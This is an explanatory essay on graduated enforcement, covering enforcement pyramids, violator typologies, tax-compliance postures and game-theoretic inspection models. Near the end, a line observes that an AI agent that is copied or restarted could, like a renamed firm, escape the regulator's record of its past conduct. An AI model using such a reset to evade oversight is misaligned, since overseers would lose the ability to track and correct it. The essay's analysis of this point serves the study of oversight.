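# Responsive regulation, enforcement pyramids and the slippery-slope model of tax compliance

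## What graduated enforcement is and where the idea came from

Graduated enforcement means responding mildly when someone first breaks a rule, and more harshly only if the mild response fails. The best-known theory of the practice is responsive regulation, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Ayres is a legal scholar who works with game theory, and Braithwaite is a criminologist who had spent much of the 1980s watching inspectors at work. Psychologists who study why people pay their taxes later reached a similar position in a different way.

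Suppose an inspector visits a nursing home and finds that the staff have tied two residents to their chairs, against the rules. Restraints save money because, as Ayres and Braithwaite point out, a home that ties up residents who might fall or disturb others can run on fewer staff hours. But the director may think she is keeping frail people safe, or she may never have read the rule. The inspector can talk with her about how other homes manage without restraints, issue a formal warning and set a date for a second visit, or fine the home that afternoon.

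The conversation takes an hour, and with a director who cares about her residents it may be enough. A director who mainly watches the wage bill will agree to everything and leave the residents tied. A fine would get that director's attention, but a conscientious one would hear it as an accusation. One administrator whom Braithwaite met in his fieldwork complained that a rival agency's inspectors "treat you as if you are doing something wrong." On a first visit the inspector usually can't tell which kind of director he is dealing with, and graduated enforcement is a policy for acting before he knows.

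The regulator is the body that applies a rule and checks whether others keep it. The regulated party is the firm, person or system whose conduct the rule governs. Compliance is conduct that meets the rule, whatever the motive. A sanction is a penalty or restriction that the regulator imposes for a violation, such as a fine, a prosecution or the loss of a licence. People who oversee AI have taken an interest in graduated enforcement because they too find violations whose cause they cannot see at first, and need responses between a simple correction and a shutdown. Some of them ask whether the same graduated responses would work only on the developer or also on an AI agent, which is an AI system that takes actions with tools over many steps.

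Publicity can also be a sanction. In *The regulatory state and beyond*, Scott notes that British watchdogs over public bodies, including the prisons inspectorate, had no formal power to punish anyone and used the press instead. He adds that the gentlest responses, advice and education, are often not in the statute. Regulators improvise them, so much of graduated enforcement depends on the discretion of individual officials.

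### Punish or persuade

Regulators and scholars disagreed about the inspector's choice long before anyone drew a pyramid. In 1980 the sociologist Albert Reiss labelled the two sides "deterrence" and "compliance". The second label is confusing because both sides want compliance in the ordinary sense. Here it means a style of enforcement in which the official tries to get the fault repaired and treats punishment as a sign that something has gone wrong.

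Deterrence means preventing violations by making their expected cost exceed their expected gain. If a firm saves $50,000 by breaking a rule and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, a purely calculating firm will comply only when the penalty is above $500,000. A regulator who thinks this way wants more inspections, larger fines, or both. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes had laid the philosophical basis for this view much earlier, arguing that lawmakers should have in mind the "bad man" who looks for a way around the law, not the good man who looks to it for guidance. Officials of the compliance school, by contrast, think most businesses are reasonable and mean to obey, so an explanation and a deadline will usually be enough.

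According to Ayres and Braithwaite, most working regulators belonged to the compliance school, and most academics who studied them belonged to the deterrence school. Conservative economists and radical criminologists, who agreed on little else, saw the inspectors' gentleness as a symptom of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. The inspectors thought the academics had no idea how to get results. Ayres and Braithwaite were about to propose an alternative, so they had some reason to make both camps look stuck. Still, the debate continued after their book. In *Regulation and the role of trust*, Gunningham (2009) looked back on more than two decades of writing about enforcement, much of it on regulatory style and the merits of an "advise and persuade" approach.

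One argument against relying mostly on punishment is that litigation is slow and expensive. A mining inspectorate that prosecutes everything will "spend more time in court than in mines", as Braithwaite put it in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, a talk of October 1989. Another is that firms under constant threat share methods of legal resistance and look for loopholes. The state writes narrower rules to close the loopholes, and inspectors end up recording small visible breaches while the underlying hazard remains. In industries where the technology changes fast, the written rules are out of date anyway, so inspectors have to ask firms to deal with new dangers. The argument against relying only on persuasion is that some firms will take advantage of it.

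Much of the case for graduated enforcement depends on whether people obey for any reason besides fear. If nobody does, a regulator has very little reason to start with a conversation. If many do, and treating them as suspects makes them stop, then every fine has a drawback that deterrence calculations leave out. Braithwaite argued that the same executive has a profit-maximising self and a law-abiding self, and that different selves prevail at different moments. This idea is hard to make precise, but it explains why he distrusted any policy that permanently sorted firms into good and bad.

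### From coal mines to the deregulation debate

Braithwaite grew up in Ipswich, a Queensland coal town where the Box Flat disaster entombed 17 miners in 1972. In *War Games*, a review of the book he eventually wrote, Elias (1984) quotes him as having "expected one day to write an angry book about death in the mines". The book, *To Punish or Persuade* (1985), was calmer than that. It studied 39 coal mine disasters and, according to the abstract carried by Prison Fellowship International, attributed them to corporate crime rather than human error or unstoppable forces of nature. Braithwaite nevertheless recommended education as well as punishment, with a wide range of sanctions, and he first proposed the enforcement pyramid in this book.

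At about the same time in the United States, the political scientist John Scholz was applying game theory to the problem. He modelled regulator and firm as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side is tempted to cheat although both do better if both cooperate. Under conditions he thought common in regulation, the regulator's best policy was tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other side's previous move. Scholz assumed that firms care only about money, while Braithwaite assumed that they also care, some of the time, about doing right. Braithwaite thought that reaching the same advice from such different premises was a good reason to take it seriously. The agreement does give the advice some support, but both arguments could still be wrong, and Braithwaite himself said in 1989 that it remained to be seen whether the result was empirically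 robust.

A third source of the idea was a survey of 96 Australian regulatory agencies that Braithwaite carried out with Peter Grabosky. They found a group of agencies that had enormous powers but almost never used them. The Reserve Bank could take over a bank, and the Broadcasting Tribunal could put a station off the air. A consumer association's lawyer described the Tribunal's method as "regulation by raised eyebrows". Braithwaite called these agencies "benign big guns" and wondered whether they could rely on mild methods because everyone knew what powers they had in reserve. He acknowledged that the survey could not settle this because it did not measure how well the agencies achieved their goals.

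Braithwaite writes on his website that he and his colleagues used the phrase "responsive regulation" for this work only after Ayres had joined them. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (2)* traces the words back to Philippe Nonet and Philip Selznick, and to Susan Silbey. In 1978, Nonet and Selznick described "responsive law" as a flexible, problem-solving stage in the growth of legal systems. In 1984, Silbey used "responsive regulation" for something she considered a cause of regulatory failure in the United States. She thought agencies had been too responsive to their public constituencies.

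By 1992 the argument over inspectors had become part of a larger one over whether the state should regulate business at all. One camp thought regulation was harming the economy and wanted less of it, while the other thought industry had captured the regulators and wanted stricter monitoring and enforcement. Ayres and Braithwaite spent a good part of their first chapter disputing an assumption both camps tended to share, that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher had presided over an age of deregulation. They called the period one of "regulatory flux", which seems fair. American enforcement actions under the Clean Water Act fell to 27 percent of their 1977 peak by 1982, but by 1984 they were 30 percent above it. The federal workplace safety agency imposed no penalty over $100,000 in Reagan's first term and 57 in his second. In Britain, Thatcher's government privatised telecommunications and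 then had to set up a new agency to watch the private companies. Some cuts did last, including American ones in consumer product safety and highway safety.

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed that governments stop choosing between the market and the state. An industry would regulate itself where that worked, and the government would make plain that it would step in, by degrees, where it didn't. This could appeal both to deregulators, who liked the light touch for firms that behaved, and to believers in strong regulation, who liked the severe penalties held in reserve. Regulatory Frontlines attributes the book's success largely to this broad appeal, together with its practical examples and its timing, when governments were reinventing themselves. But the theory's breadth also made it difficult to prove wrong, since Ayres and Braithwaite denied that it was a defined programme and called it "an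 attitude". The book also held several ideas that had little to do with inspectors and fines, such as giving citizen groups a seat in regulatory negotiations to guard against capture, and having the state ratify and enforce companies' own rulebooks. Braithwaite has since maintained that flexible listening matters more to the theory than the pyramid does, but regulators mostly adopted the pyramid.

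### The pyramid and the tax model

An enforcement pyramid is a ranked set of responses, with persuasion at the wide base and the severest sanction at the narrow top. The usual example runs from a conversation through warnings, fines and prosecution to the loss of a licence. The width of each layer shows how often the regulator uses it. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up when the regulated party refuses to cooperate, and comes back down when cooperation returns. Ayres and Braithwaite's distinctive claim is that a regulator who can credibly escalate to the top will seldom have to, because firms that can see where refusal leads will settle matters at the base. *Designing safer health care through responsive regulation* applies this argument to hospitals, where staff who admit an error can expect people to learn from it, while those who cover one up risk escalation.

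Since the response depends on what the regulated party does after the violation, two nursing homes that broke the same rule on the same day may be treated differently. Lawyers have objected that this violates the rule of law, which requires that like cases be treated alike. Scott thinks regulators can meet the objection by publishing their enforcement policies and practices. That works well when the policy is a general rule, such as a warning for any home that removes its restraints within a week and a fine for any that does not, but much less well when the decision depends on an inspector's impression of the director's attitude.

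The tax model comes from the University of Vienna. In *Enforced versus voluntary tax compliance*, Kirchler, Hoelzl and Wahl (2008) distinguish two reasons people pay tax. Enforced compliance comes from fear of detection and punishment and grows with the authority's power, which they define as taxpayers' perception that the authority can detect evasion and punish it. Voluntary compliance comes from a felt obligation and grows with trust, the belief that the authority means well and works for the common good. They named the model the "slippery slope" framework, a term they owe to Henk Elffers, because compliance tends to slide. Once trust has fallen, taxpayers see hostility in an ordinary audit and feel entitled to hide more, which leads to a more thorough audit.

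Kirchler and colleagues say that responsive regulation fits well with their framework, and the two do overlap. Both theories need sanctions. In the tax model, fines that are too low make the authority look weak and reduce honest taxpayers' trust in it. Ayres and Braithwaite likewise want cheats punished partly so that responsible companies will keep thinking the system is fair. Both theories also hold that a misplaced sanction destroys cooperation the authority would otherwise have had. A heavy fine for an honest filing error makes a taxpayer less cooperative, in roughly the same way that the inspector's fine affects the conscientious director.

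The enforcement pyramid prescribes what an official should do next, based on what a firm did last time. The slippery-slope model describes how taxpayers see the tax authority, so two tax offices with identical audit rates and fines can occupy quite different positions in it. An official may therefore follow the pyramid correctly and still do damage. An audit that is the proper next step after a refusal can look like persecution in a country where few people trust the tax office, and an official cannot foresee that from the order of the steps alone.

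## Working out why a rule was broken

The nursing home inspector could decide more easily if he knew why the director had tied up her residents. Robert Kagan, a political scientist, and John Scholz thought inspectors should try to find out. In 1984 they described three kinds of rule-breaking firm. The amoral calculator breaks a rule when it expects to profit. The political citizen normally obeys, but objects on principle to a particular rule or to the way officials apply it. The incompetent organization means to comply but fails because it is poorly managed. An inspector should act as a police officer toward the calculator, a negotiator toward the citizen and a consultant toward the incompetent organization.

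The typology came from interviews that Kagan, Scholz and their assistants held with inspectors and senior officials at federal, state and city agencies, mostly in California, and with managers at 20 companies, including steel foundries, oil refineries and nursing homes. Kagan and Scholz acknowledged that the sample was not systematic. The interviews are therefore decent evidence that both regulators and managers explain violations in these three ways, but they don't show how common each kind is.

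Kagan and Scholz were mainly worried about agencies that explain every violation the same way. An official of the US Food and Drug Administration told them that his was "a law enforcement agency, not a service agency". He said that if his inspectors saw a man picking his nose while handling shrimp, they would cite the section of the Act he had violated rather than suggest that the factory buy him gloves.

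### One machine, three explanations

Suppose an inspector finds a metal press running without its guard, the cover that keeps the operator's hands away from the moving parts.

In the first factory, the guard for a press is leaning against the wall, and the operators earn a bonus for every hundred parts. The inspector found the same press unguarded last year. The firm refitted the guard in time for his follow-up visit, and the production records suggest that it came off again the next morning. If the guard costs the firm $30,000 a year in lost output and last year's fine was $2,000, the money is enough to explain the breach. The inspector should collect evidence, seek a penalty larger than the gain and come back unannounced. If he mistakes this firm for a badly run one and offers it safety training, it will keep profiting from the breach for several more months.

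In the second factory, the manager leads the inspector to the press herself. She removed the guard because operators kept reaching around it to clear jams, and she installed a light beam that stops the press when a hand crosses it. She wrote to the agency about this in the spring, and every other machine in the building has its guard. The inspector should ask to see the beam tested, then either accept it or explain what the guard does that the beam can't. A fine would probably get the guard back on the press, but the operators would go back to reaching around it, and the manager would be less willing to tell the agency anything in future. Her silence would be a loss because firms that object to a rule are sometimes right. In 1978 an American court struck down a federal rule on truck brakes after hearing evidence that the new braking systems were unreliable and might even have caused more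 accidents.

The manager of the third factory is surprised to hear that the guard is missing. A mechanic took it off in March to replace a bearing, and nobody had the job of checking that he put it back. The fire extinguishers are also out of date, and the accident book is blank. Neither of these lapses saves much money, and scattered violations that bring the firm no gain are probably the best sign of incompetence an inspector can find. The inspector should help the manager decide who checks the guards and how often. If he only fines the firm, the accounts department will pay and the guard may well be left off again after the next repair.

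Even the consultant needs some legal authority. Kagan and Scholz often heard that workers refused to use protective equipment, including machine guards, because it got in their way. Several company safety managers said foremen cooperated more when told that the law required a change.

### Bowles's estimate

An inspector who can't tell why a firm broke a rule might fall back on how common each kind of firm is. The figures that writers on enforcement tend to repeat come from Chester Bowles, who ran the American Office of Price Administration during the Second World War. Scholz (1984) reports them in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*: about 20 percent of firms will comply with any rule unconditionally, about 5 percent will always disobey, and the other 75 percent are likely to comply, but only if the threat to punish the 5 percent is convincing.

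These figures are an administrator's impression, which Bowles published in 1971, a quarter of a century after the war. He was recalling price controls in wartime, when patriotism presumably encouraged compliance, and there is no reason to expect the same shares among nursing homes or taxpayers today. It is also unclear whether he was describing people or firms, because Kagan and Scholz give the figures as shares of the population and Scholz gives them as shares of firms.

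The figures would also be hard to check. A firm in the 75 percent complies when enforcement is convincing, like the unconditional compliers, and breaks the rule when it is not, like the incorrigible firms, so a count of violations can't show which group it belongs to. If Bowles's numbers are exact, only the 50 incorrigible firms in every 1,000 break the rule under a regulator whom firms take seriously, and an inspector who assumes that every violator is incorrigible is right. If the threat loses its force, 800 firms break the rule, and about 94 percent of them would have complied under a regulator they took seriously. An inspector who finds a missing guard can therefore infer less about a firm's character where enforcement is weak.

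Bowles's idea matters more than his numbers. If most firms watch what happens to cheats, penalizing one calculating firm also helps keep uninspected firms cooperating. Scholz thought civic duty alone was unlikely to explain so much voluntary compliance, and his game-theory model derives conditional cooperation from self-interest. But a manager who feels foolish obeying a rule that her rivals ignore would behave the same way. Bowles's scheme leaves out incompetent firms because he sorted people by their willingness to obey, not their ability.

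### Motivational postures

Valerie Braithwaite, who directed a tax research centre at the Australian National University, approached the problem from the other side. Instead of asking what caused a violation, she asked how people place themselves in relation to the authority. Braithwaite, Murphy and Reinhart (2005), in *The threat of taxation*, describe a motivational posture as the signals by which people show how much social distance they want from an authority. In *Resistant and dismissive defiance towards tax authorities*, Valerie Braithwaite lists five of these postures:

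- Commitment: the person believes in the system and feels obliged to do her part.
- Capitulation: she accepts the authority and goes along with it, without much enthusiasm.
- Resistance: she thinks the authority is unfair or out to catch people, and she pushes back.
- Disengagement: she has stopped caring what the authority wants and keeps away from it.
- Game-playing: she treats the law as a set of obstacles for clever people to get around.

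A taxpayer's posture is more useful for predicting how she will react to the tax office's next letter or visit than for telling whether she has broken a rule. A resister may pay every dollar she owes while complaining about the office, and a committed taxpayer may add up her income wrongly.

An inspector's chance of repairing the relationship depends a good deal on whether the person objects to how the authority behaves or to its having authority at all. Braithwaite and her colleagues recount earlier research on nursing homes, in which rifts between directors and inspectors mostly healed when the dispute was over process and the inspectors gave directors time to adjust. They did not heal when directors had lost hope in the regulatory system and its goals. *Motivations for Tax Compliance* (2018), a study of small businesses in New Zealand, similarly suggests that fair treatment and better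 tax knowledge can reduce resistance, while disengagement and game-playing come from people who question why the authority exists, and are harder to deal with. The angriest person an inspector meets may therefore be one of the easier ones to win back.

### Why the diagnosis may be wrong

The New Zealand businesses also held more than one posture at a time, and cooperated or defied depending on the circumstances. Kagan and Scholz's types overlap too. They noted that a businessman who breaks a rule to save money may afterwards convince himself that the rule was unreasonable. He may be sincere by the time the inspector arrives, and an interview will then not show whether he is a calculator or a citizen. A calculator who cares about his firm's reputation over many years may also act much like a good citizen. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, point to research, including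 work on nursing homes, that questions whether the three reasons are distinct.

Some violators fit none of the types. Braithwaite, Murphy and Reinhart studied Australians who had invested in mass-marketed tax schemes that the tax office later disallowed. They contrast a taxpayer who knows what sort of mistake she made when she forgot to declare her bank interest with an investor who enters a newly advertised scheme and isn't sure he has broken any law. Many of these investors took offence at being called tax cheats and organised against the amended tax bills.

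Pearce and Tombs (1990) made a different objection to the typology, from the left. In *Ideology, Hegemony, and Empiricism*, they argued that neither logic nor evidence supports the view that corporations are mostly political citizens or bunglers who need advice more than punishment. This does not refute the typology, because Kagan and Scholz never denied that calculators exist, but it draws attention to a bias in how inspectors might use it. If inspectors advise incompetent firms and fine calculating ones, calculating firms have a reason to appear incompetent.

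However, punishment does not seem to work as well on managers as it should if they were calculators. John Braithwaite and Makkai (1991), in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, interviewed 410 chief executives of small organizations in the nursing home industry and compared their answers with official compliance records. They found partial support for the idea that a higher chance of detection improves compliance, but none for the idea that more certain or more severe sanctions do. True calculators should respond to all three, although the range of sanctions in that industry was narrow.

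Even a correct diagnosis can go out of date. A California official told Kagan and Scholz that his nursing home inspectors were told to treat each visit as a potential prosecution, because a change of staff could turn a good home bad in a couple of weeks. Firms can also exploit a good record. Scholz reports that many federal workplace safety inspectors could recall at least one firm that cooperated until inspections became casual, then began to evade the rules in secret. Crusading inspectors have made the opposite mistake, insisting that firms with exceptional safety programmes make expensive changes that would hardly have reduced the danger.

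### Letting the response decide

Supporters of the enforcement pyramid reasonably reply that the inspector doesn't need to know a firm's type in advance, because the firm's response will reveal it. He can start the same way in all three factories, with an explanation, a one-week deadline and a clear account of what will happen if nothing changes. The badly run firm refits the guard once someone points out the problem. The manager with the light beam asks for a meeting. The calculating firm stalls, and the inspector moves up a step. Valerie Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, accordingly rejects any formula that assumes everyone will respond to regulation in the same way.

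This approach also makes feigned cooperation less of a problem. A calculator who pretends to be a good citizen by putting the guard back on, and leaving it on, has done what the inspector wanted. Feigned cooperation is still a problem when the firm can undo the repair as soon as the inspector leaves.

But a firm's response shows whether it has cooperated much more clearly than it shows why. The badly run factory may miss the deadline because the letter sat in the wrong tray, and an inspector who takes this for defiance will escalate against a firm that needed help. In Valerie Braithwaite's own account, regulators escalate when "genuine effort" is absent, and under the Australian tax office's version of the pyramid, officers note how far an offender criticises his own conduct and is prepared to make amends. Both require officials to judge motive. So the pyramid mostly postpones the diagnosis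 rather than removing the need for it, though an inspector who makes it after a week has better evidence than on the first day.

The firm may also interpret escalation differently from how the inspector intends it. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) hypothesizes that tit-for-tat works only to the extent that regulators can bring the law and people's moral views closer together. The manager with the light beam already thinks the rule is wrong, and a fine for sticking to her view would confirm her opinion of the agency.

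The main danger of waiting for a response is the harm that can happen in the meantime. Let *p* be the probability that a violator will ignore a warning, *H* the expected harm while the inspector waits, and *L* the loss from punishing a violator who would have cooperated. If we ignore other effects, warning first is better when *pH* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*L*. If one violator in ten ignores warnings, warning first is better as long as *H* is less than nine times *L*. This is nearly always true for a late form or a missing signature. It may not be true for a press that could take off an operator's hand during a week's grace period. For a hazard that could kill hundreds of people, warning first is worse even if *p* is very small.

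The inspector can order the firm to stop the press until the guard is back, without accusing anyone, and work out afterwards why it was missing. Stopping one press for an afternoon costs little, but stopping a whole refinery is among the harshest things a regulator can do, so an inspector there can't remove the danger and stay at the bottom of the pyramid. Baldwin and Black accept that potentially catastrophic risks may call for going straight to the upper levels, and they favour diagnosis before response at least where the analysis takes few resources. It often takes few, since an inspector who reads the firm's file before visiting may already know that this is the third time the guard has come off.

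## When opening with cooperation pays

Scholz showed in 1984 that an inspector who opens with a conversation doesn't have to rely on the firm's good faith. Even a firm that cares only about money may respond to a mild opening by cooperating, provided that it expects to meet the agency again and the agency remembers how the firm behaved last time.

### The enforcement dilemma

Scholz took his main example from two air pollution cases in California. In one district, a firm and its regulator agreed on changes to the production process that cut hydrocarbon emissions more than the legally required scrubber would have, at considerably lower cost. In the other, a firm fought a similar rule for years, which delayed its own modernisation, then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it badly. Scholz put rough figures on these two outcomes and invented two more, in which one side takes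 advantage of the other.

| | The agency is flexible | The agency enforces to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| The firm complies | Firm pays $2m, emissions fall 100 tons | Firm pays $4m, emissions fall 125 tons |
| The firm evades | Firm pays $1m, emissions fall 50 tons | Firm pays $3m, emissions fall 75 tons |

The firm's costs are highest when it pays for its own solution and the agency then makes it install the scrubber as well, and lowest when it misleads a flexible agency about how much it has cut its emissions.

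Suppose the two sides meet only once and choose at the same time. The firm saves $1 million by evading if the agency is flexible. It saves the same amount if the agency is strict, because a legal battle costs less than harassment. The agency gets 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the firm does. So they end up in the legal battle, at $3 million and 75 tons, although both would have preferred $2 million and 100 tons.

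Both sides in the cooperative district had worried about this. The firm had to develop its alternative without formal approval, and the agency had to let it proceed without knowing whether the firm's estimates were right. The firm sent formal letters recording its progress, but the agency would discuss them only unofficially, by telephone.

### How the next encounter changes the sums

Now suppose they meet every year and the agency plays tit-for-tat, being strict only in the year after the firm evades. Let *w* be the value to the firm today of a dollar in the next round. It is less than 1 because firms discount the future and there may be no next round.

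A firm that always complies pays 2 + 2*w* + 2*w*² and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − *w*) million dollars. A firm that always evades pays 1 in the first year and 3 in every later year, or 1 + 3*w*/(1 − *w*). A firm could also evade every other year, paying 1 when it evades and 4 when it complies, because the agency is then still punishing it for the year before. Always complying is cheaper than either plan when *w* is above 0.5.

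Game theorists call the four payoffs temptation (*t*), reward (*r*), punishment (*p*) and the sucker's payoff (*s*). For this firm they are −1, −2, −3 and −4. Robert Axelrod, the political scientist whose work on repeated games Scholz was using, had proved that if neither permanent evasion nor alternation beats steady cooperation against tit-for-tat, no other strategy does. The firm will therefore cooperate from the start if

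*w* ≥ max[(*t* − *r*)/(*t* − *p*), (*t* − *r*)/(*r* − *s*)].

The first fraction rules out permanent evasion and the second rules out alternation. Both equal 0.5 here. Scholz estimated that an average industrial corporation, with a cost of capital of about 20 percent, would have a *w* of roughly 0.8. At that value, steady compliance costs the firm $10 million in present value, alternation about $11.7 million and permanent evasion $13 million.

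Scholz added a condition for firms that reconsider partway through. A firm that evaded last year and now faces strict enforcement can comply, which costs $4 million this year and $2 million a year afterwards, or keep evading at $3 million a year. With *w* at 0.8, complying costs $12 million in total and evading costs $15 million, so the firm should comply. This works only because the agency forgives, since a firm permanently blacklisted for one evasion would have no reason to stop evading.

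The agency risks fairly little by cooperating first. Compared with being strict towards every firm, it loses 25 tons once on each firm that was always going to evade and gains 25 tons a year on each firm that reciprocates. If the agency also values each year's results at 0.8 times the previous year's, the yearly gain is worth 125 tons in total, and opening with cooperation does better than strictness as long as more than one firm in six reciprocates. Bowles's guess that 95 percent of firms would comply under a credible threat is well above that threshold, though the threshold, like the rest of this calculation, depends on Scholz's rough figures.

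A second, hypothetical example, about workplace safety, shows how easily the threshold can move. It starts at 0.67 and falls to 0.23 if a flexible agency lets firms use methods that are 10 percent cheaper. But if inspectors get better at finding small faults in firms that mostly comply, raising the cost of complying from $9,400 to $9,550, the threshold rises to 0.92, and few firms are that patient. A firm cooperates partly to be left alone, so an inspector who cites every trivial fault at a good firm may be removing its reason to cooperate. Raising every firm's expected penalty by the same amount would not move the threshold, because only the difference between how the agency treats cooperative and evasive firms affects it.

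### Misread moves

All of this assumes that each side sees correctly what the other has done. Suppose an inspector trusts a faulty gauge and concludes that a compliant firm evaded. In the second year the agency is strict, and the firm, which has complied again, pays $4 million. In the third year the agency turns flexible because it saw the firm comply, but the firm, if it also plays tit-for-tat, evades because the agency was strict. In the fourth year the agency is strict again, and the firm, copying last year's flexibility, complies. This cycle can continue indefinitely, with each side punishing the other for the last punishment. The firm pays $2.5 million a year on average instead of $2 million, and the agency gets 87.5 tons instead of 100. A second mistake might restore cooperation, or it might leave them in a permanent legal battle.

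This feud starts only if the firm retaliates, out of resentment or to discourage the agency from harassing it again. A purely calculating firm would accept the one bad year and keep complying. But managers do resent false accusations, so a firm that retaliates may be more realistic.

Scholz (1997), in *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, suggested that intermediate penalties could soften the effects of such mistakes and help the two sides return to cooperation sooner. If each side answers a hostile act with one half as severe, the third reply is only an eighth as severe as the original act; under plain tit-for-tat, it would be just as severe. The agency can also be milder than plain tit-for-tat requires. One evasion saves the firm $1 million, so with *w* at 0.8, a penalty that costs it $1.25 million the next year is enough to cancel the gain. Full strictness costs a firm that has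 returned to compliance, or one that was wrongly accused, an extra $2 million.

However, if the first response is only a warning, and the firm keeps what it saved before the warning came, any calculating firm can evade once and then comply. A regulator that opens with warnings has to accept some of this or make firms give up those savings when they fix the violation. Another of Braithwaite's reasons for wanting graded sanctions was that an agency whose only power is to revoke a licence can seldom do so for an ordinary violation, so firms have little reason to fear that it will.

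### Harrington's two inspection groups

Tit-for-tat works in Scholz's example because the legal battle is expensive. Many agencies can't threaten anything so costly, because statutes cap their fines, large penalties for small faults look unfair, or the firm has too little money to pay. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington asked why American firms seemed to comply with pollution rules most of the time even though the expected fine (the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it) was small compared with the cost of complying. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, reports that Connecticut knew of about 800 violations in an average year and imposed penalties averaging $221 in 21 of them.

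Bad data may partly explain why compliance appears high even though fines are small. Heyes notes that officials usually list a source of pollution as compliant unless they have shown otherwise. In 1979 the General Accounting Office, which audits the American government, estimated that only 3 percent of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. Harrington's model therefore shows how small fines could support a fair amount of compliance, but it doesn't show that they did.

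Cason and Gangadharan (2006) explain the model clearly in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. The agency divides firms into a lenient group, which it inspects rarely, and a strict group, which it inspects often. If it catches a firm in the lenient group violating the rules, it moves that firm to the strict group. A firm in the strict group that passes an inspection has some chance of moving back.

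In this example, a firm pays 10 per period to comply, or a fine of 25 if an inspector catches it in violation. Inspectors visit with probability 0.1 in the lenient group and 0.5 in the strict group. A firm that passes an inspection in the strict group returns to the lenient one with probability 0.2. The firm discounts future costs by a factor of 0.9 per period. Its total discounted costs under each plan are as follows.

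| The firm's plan | Total cost, starting in the lenient group | Total cost, starting in the strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 100 | 100 |
| Violate when lenient, comply when strict | 49 | 76 |
| Always violate | 72 | 125 |

The second plan is cheapest from either starting point. In each period, a firm in the lenient group has a 0.1 chance of moving to the strict group, and a firm in the strict group has a 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 chance of moving back. Over time, the firm spends half its periods in each group and complies half the time. The agency inspects it at an average rate of 0.3. If the agency spread the same inspections evenly, the expected fine would always be 0.3 × 25 = 7.5, which is less than 10, so the firm would never comply.

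Ordinary deterrence alone explains why this firm complies in the strict group, where the expected fine is 12.5. Harrington's more surprising result appears if the fine falls to 18. The expected fine in the strict group is then 9, and the firm could save 1 per period by violating. It still complies because returning to the lenient group would be worth about 29, so a one-in-ten chance of being there next period is worth about 2.6 now. This effect, which economists call leverage, holds in this example until the fine drops to about 14.5.

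In Harrington's model, only firms in the strict group comply. Firms with clean records use their leniency to violate the rule, whereas in Scholz's model a firm that earns leniency by complying continues to comply. A new firm that starts in Harrington's lenient group will violate for ten periods on average before an inspector catches it. Harrington's model therefore gives a good reason to let firms win leniency back, but only a weak reason to offer it to new firms.

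Real firms also have different compliance costs. With a fine of 25, using two groups makes firms with costs between 2.5 and about 17 comply half the time. Inspecting all firms at the same rate makes every firm with costs below 7.5 comply all the time. Switching to two groups would therefore make firms with costs between 7.5 and about 17 comply more and firms with costs between 2.5 and 7.5 comply less. Whether the agency gains overall depends on how many firms of each kind it has, which it may not know. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, objected that Harrington's results rely heavily on the assumption that firms are identical and their costs are known, and may not hold without it.

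Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 students, who chose repeatedly whether to comply or violate for small sums of money. In one set of rounds, complying cost 200 and the expected fine in the strict group was 150. The model predicts that a player in that group who maximizes earnings will always comply if passing an inspection brings a 90 percent chance of release, and always violate if the chance is 10 percent. The students violated 37 percent of the time in the first case and 49 percent in the second, so the prospect of release influenced them, but much less than the model predicts.

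American air pollution enforcement has a similar structure. The Environmental Protection Agency can designate a plant with serious or repeated violations a "high priority violator", which brings more inspections and larger fines until the plant has resolved every outstanding violation. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, describe a Texas oil refinery that received the designation in 2011 after a closed valve caused a leak. Its next small release brought double the usual fine, and it left the list in 2013 after investing twice in pollution control and monitoring. Using seven years of records on American plants, Blundell and colleagues estimated that if the agency ignored plants' histories, pollution damage would rise by 164 percent with total fines unchanged, or fines would have to rise by 519 percent to keep the damage the same. These simulations assume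 that plants weigh future costs rationally, so they estimate the effect of leverage under that assumption but can't show that the assumption is true.

### What both models assume

Both models apply only to repeated interactions. A firm near bankruptcy cares little about next year's treatment, and in the last round *w* is zero. Scholz also worked out that if firms expect a change that will make cooperation unrewarding, such as weaker sanctions, they will stop cooperating some time before it arrives.

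Agencies that open with cooperation also need to detect evasion reasonably quickly. Scholz treated uncertainty as a longer round, because a firm has little to fear until the agency knows what it did. A firm that gives next year a weight of 0.8 gives a response three years away a weight of 0.51 and one four years away 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, an agency that takes four years to discover an evasion loses the firm's cooperation. Such delays are plausible where inspectors are few. The federal workplace safety agency had one inspector for every 1,515 sites, while California's dairy inspectorate had one for every 63. Inspectors must also avoid accusing innocent firms too often. Some versions of the two-group model add a third group for habitual offenders, which firms can never leave. Cason and Gangadharan point out that if inspections sometimes produce false accusations, every firm eventually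 ends up in that group.

The agency also has to know that it is dealing with the same firm as last time. A company that closes and reopens under another name is treated cooperatively again, and an AI agent that its operator can copy or restart could pose the same problem. Firms must also be able to recognise the agency's strategy. Scholz thought tit-for-tat's simplicity helped, since a firm can soon work out that evasion brings retaliation and that compliance ends it.

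Finally, the regulator has to keep its word, and it may be tempted not to. Scholz imagined an agency with 100 firms and a fixed budget of $100 per firm, which plans to spend only $80 on each cooperative one. As more firms cooperate, the agency spends the savings on inspecting everyone more closely. Once they all cooperate, each faces $100 worth of scrutiny, the same as when they all evaded. No firm can escape this by evading alone, because the agency could then spend much of its budget on that firm. If the firms resisted together, though, cooperation would probably collapse.

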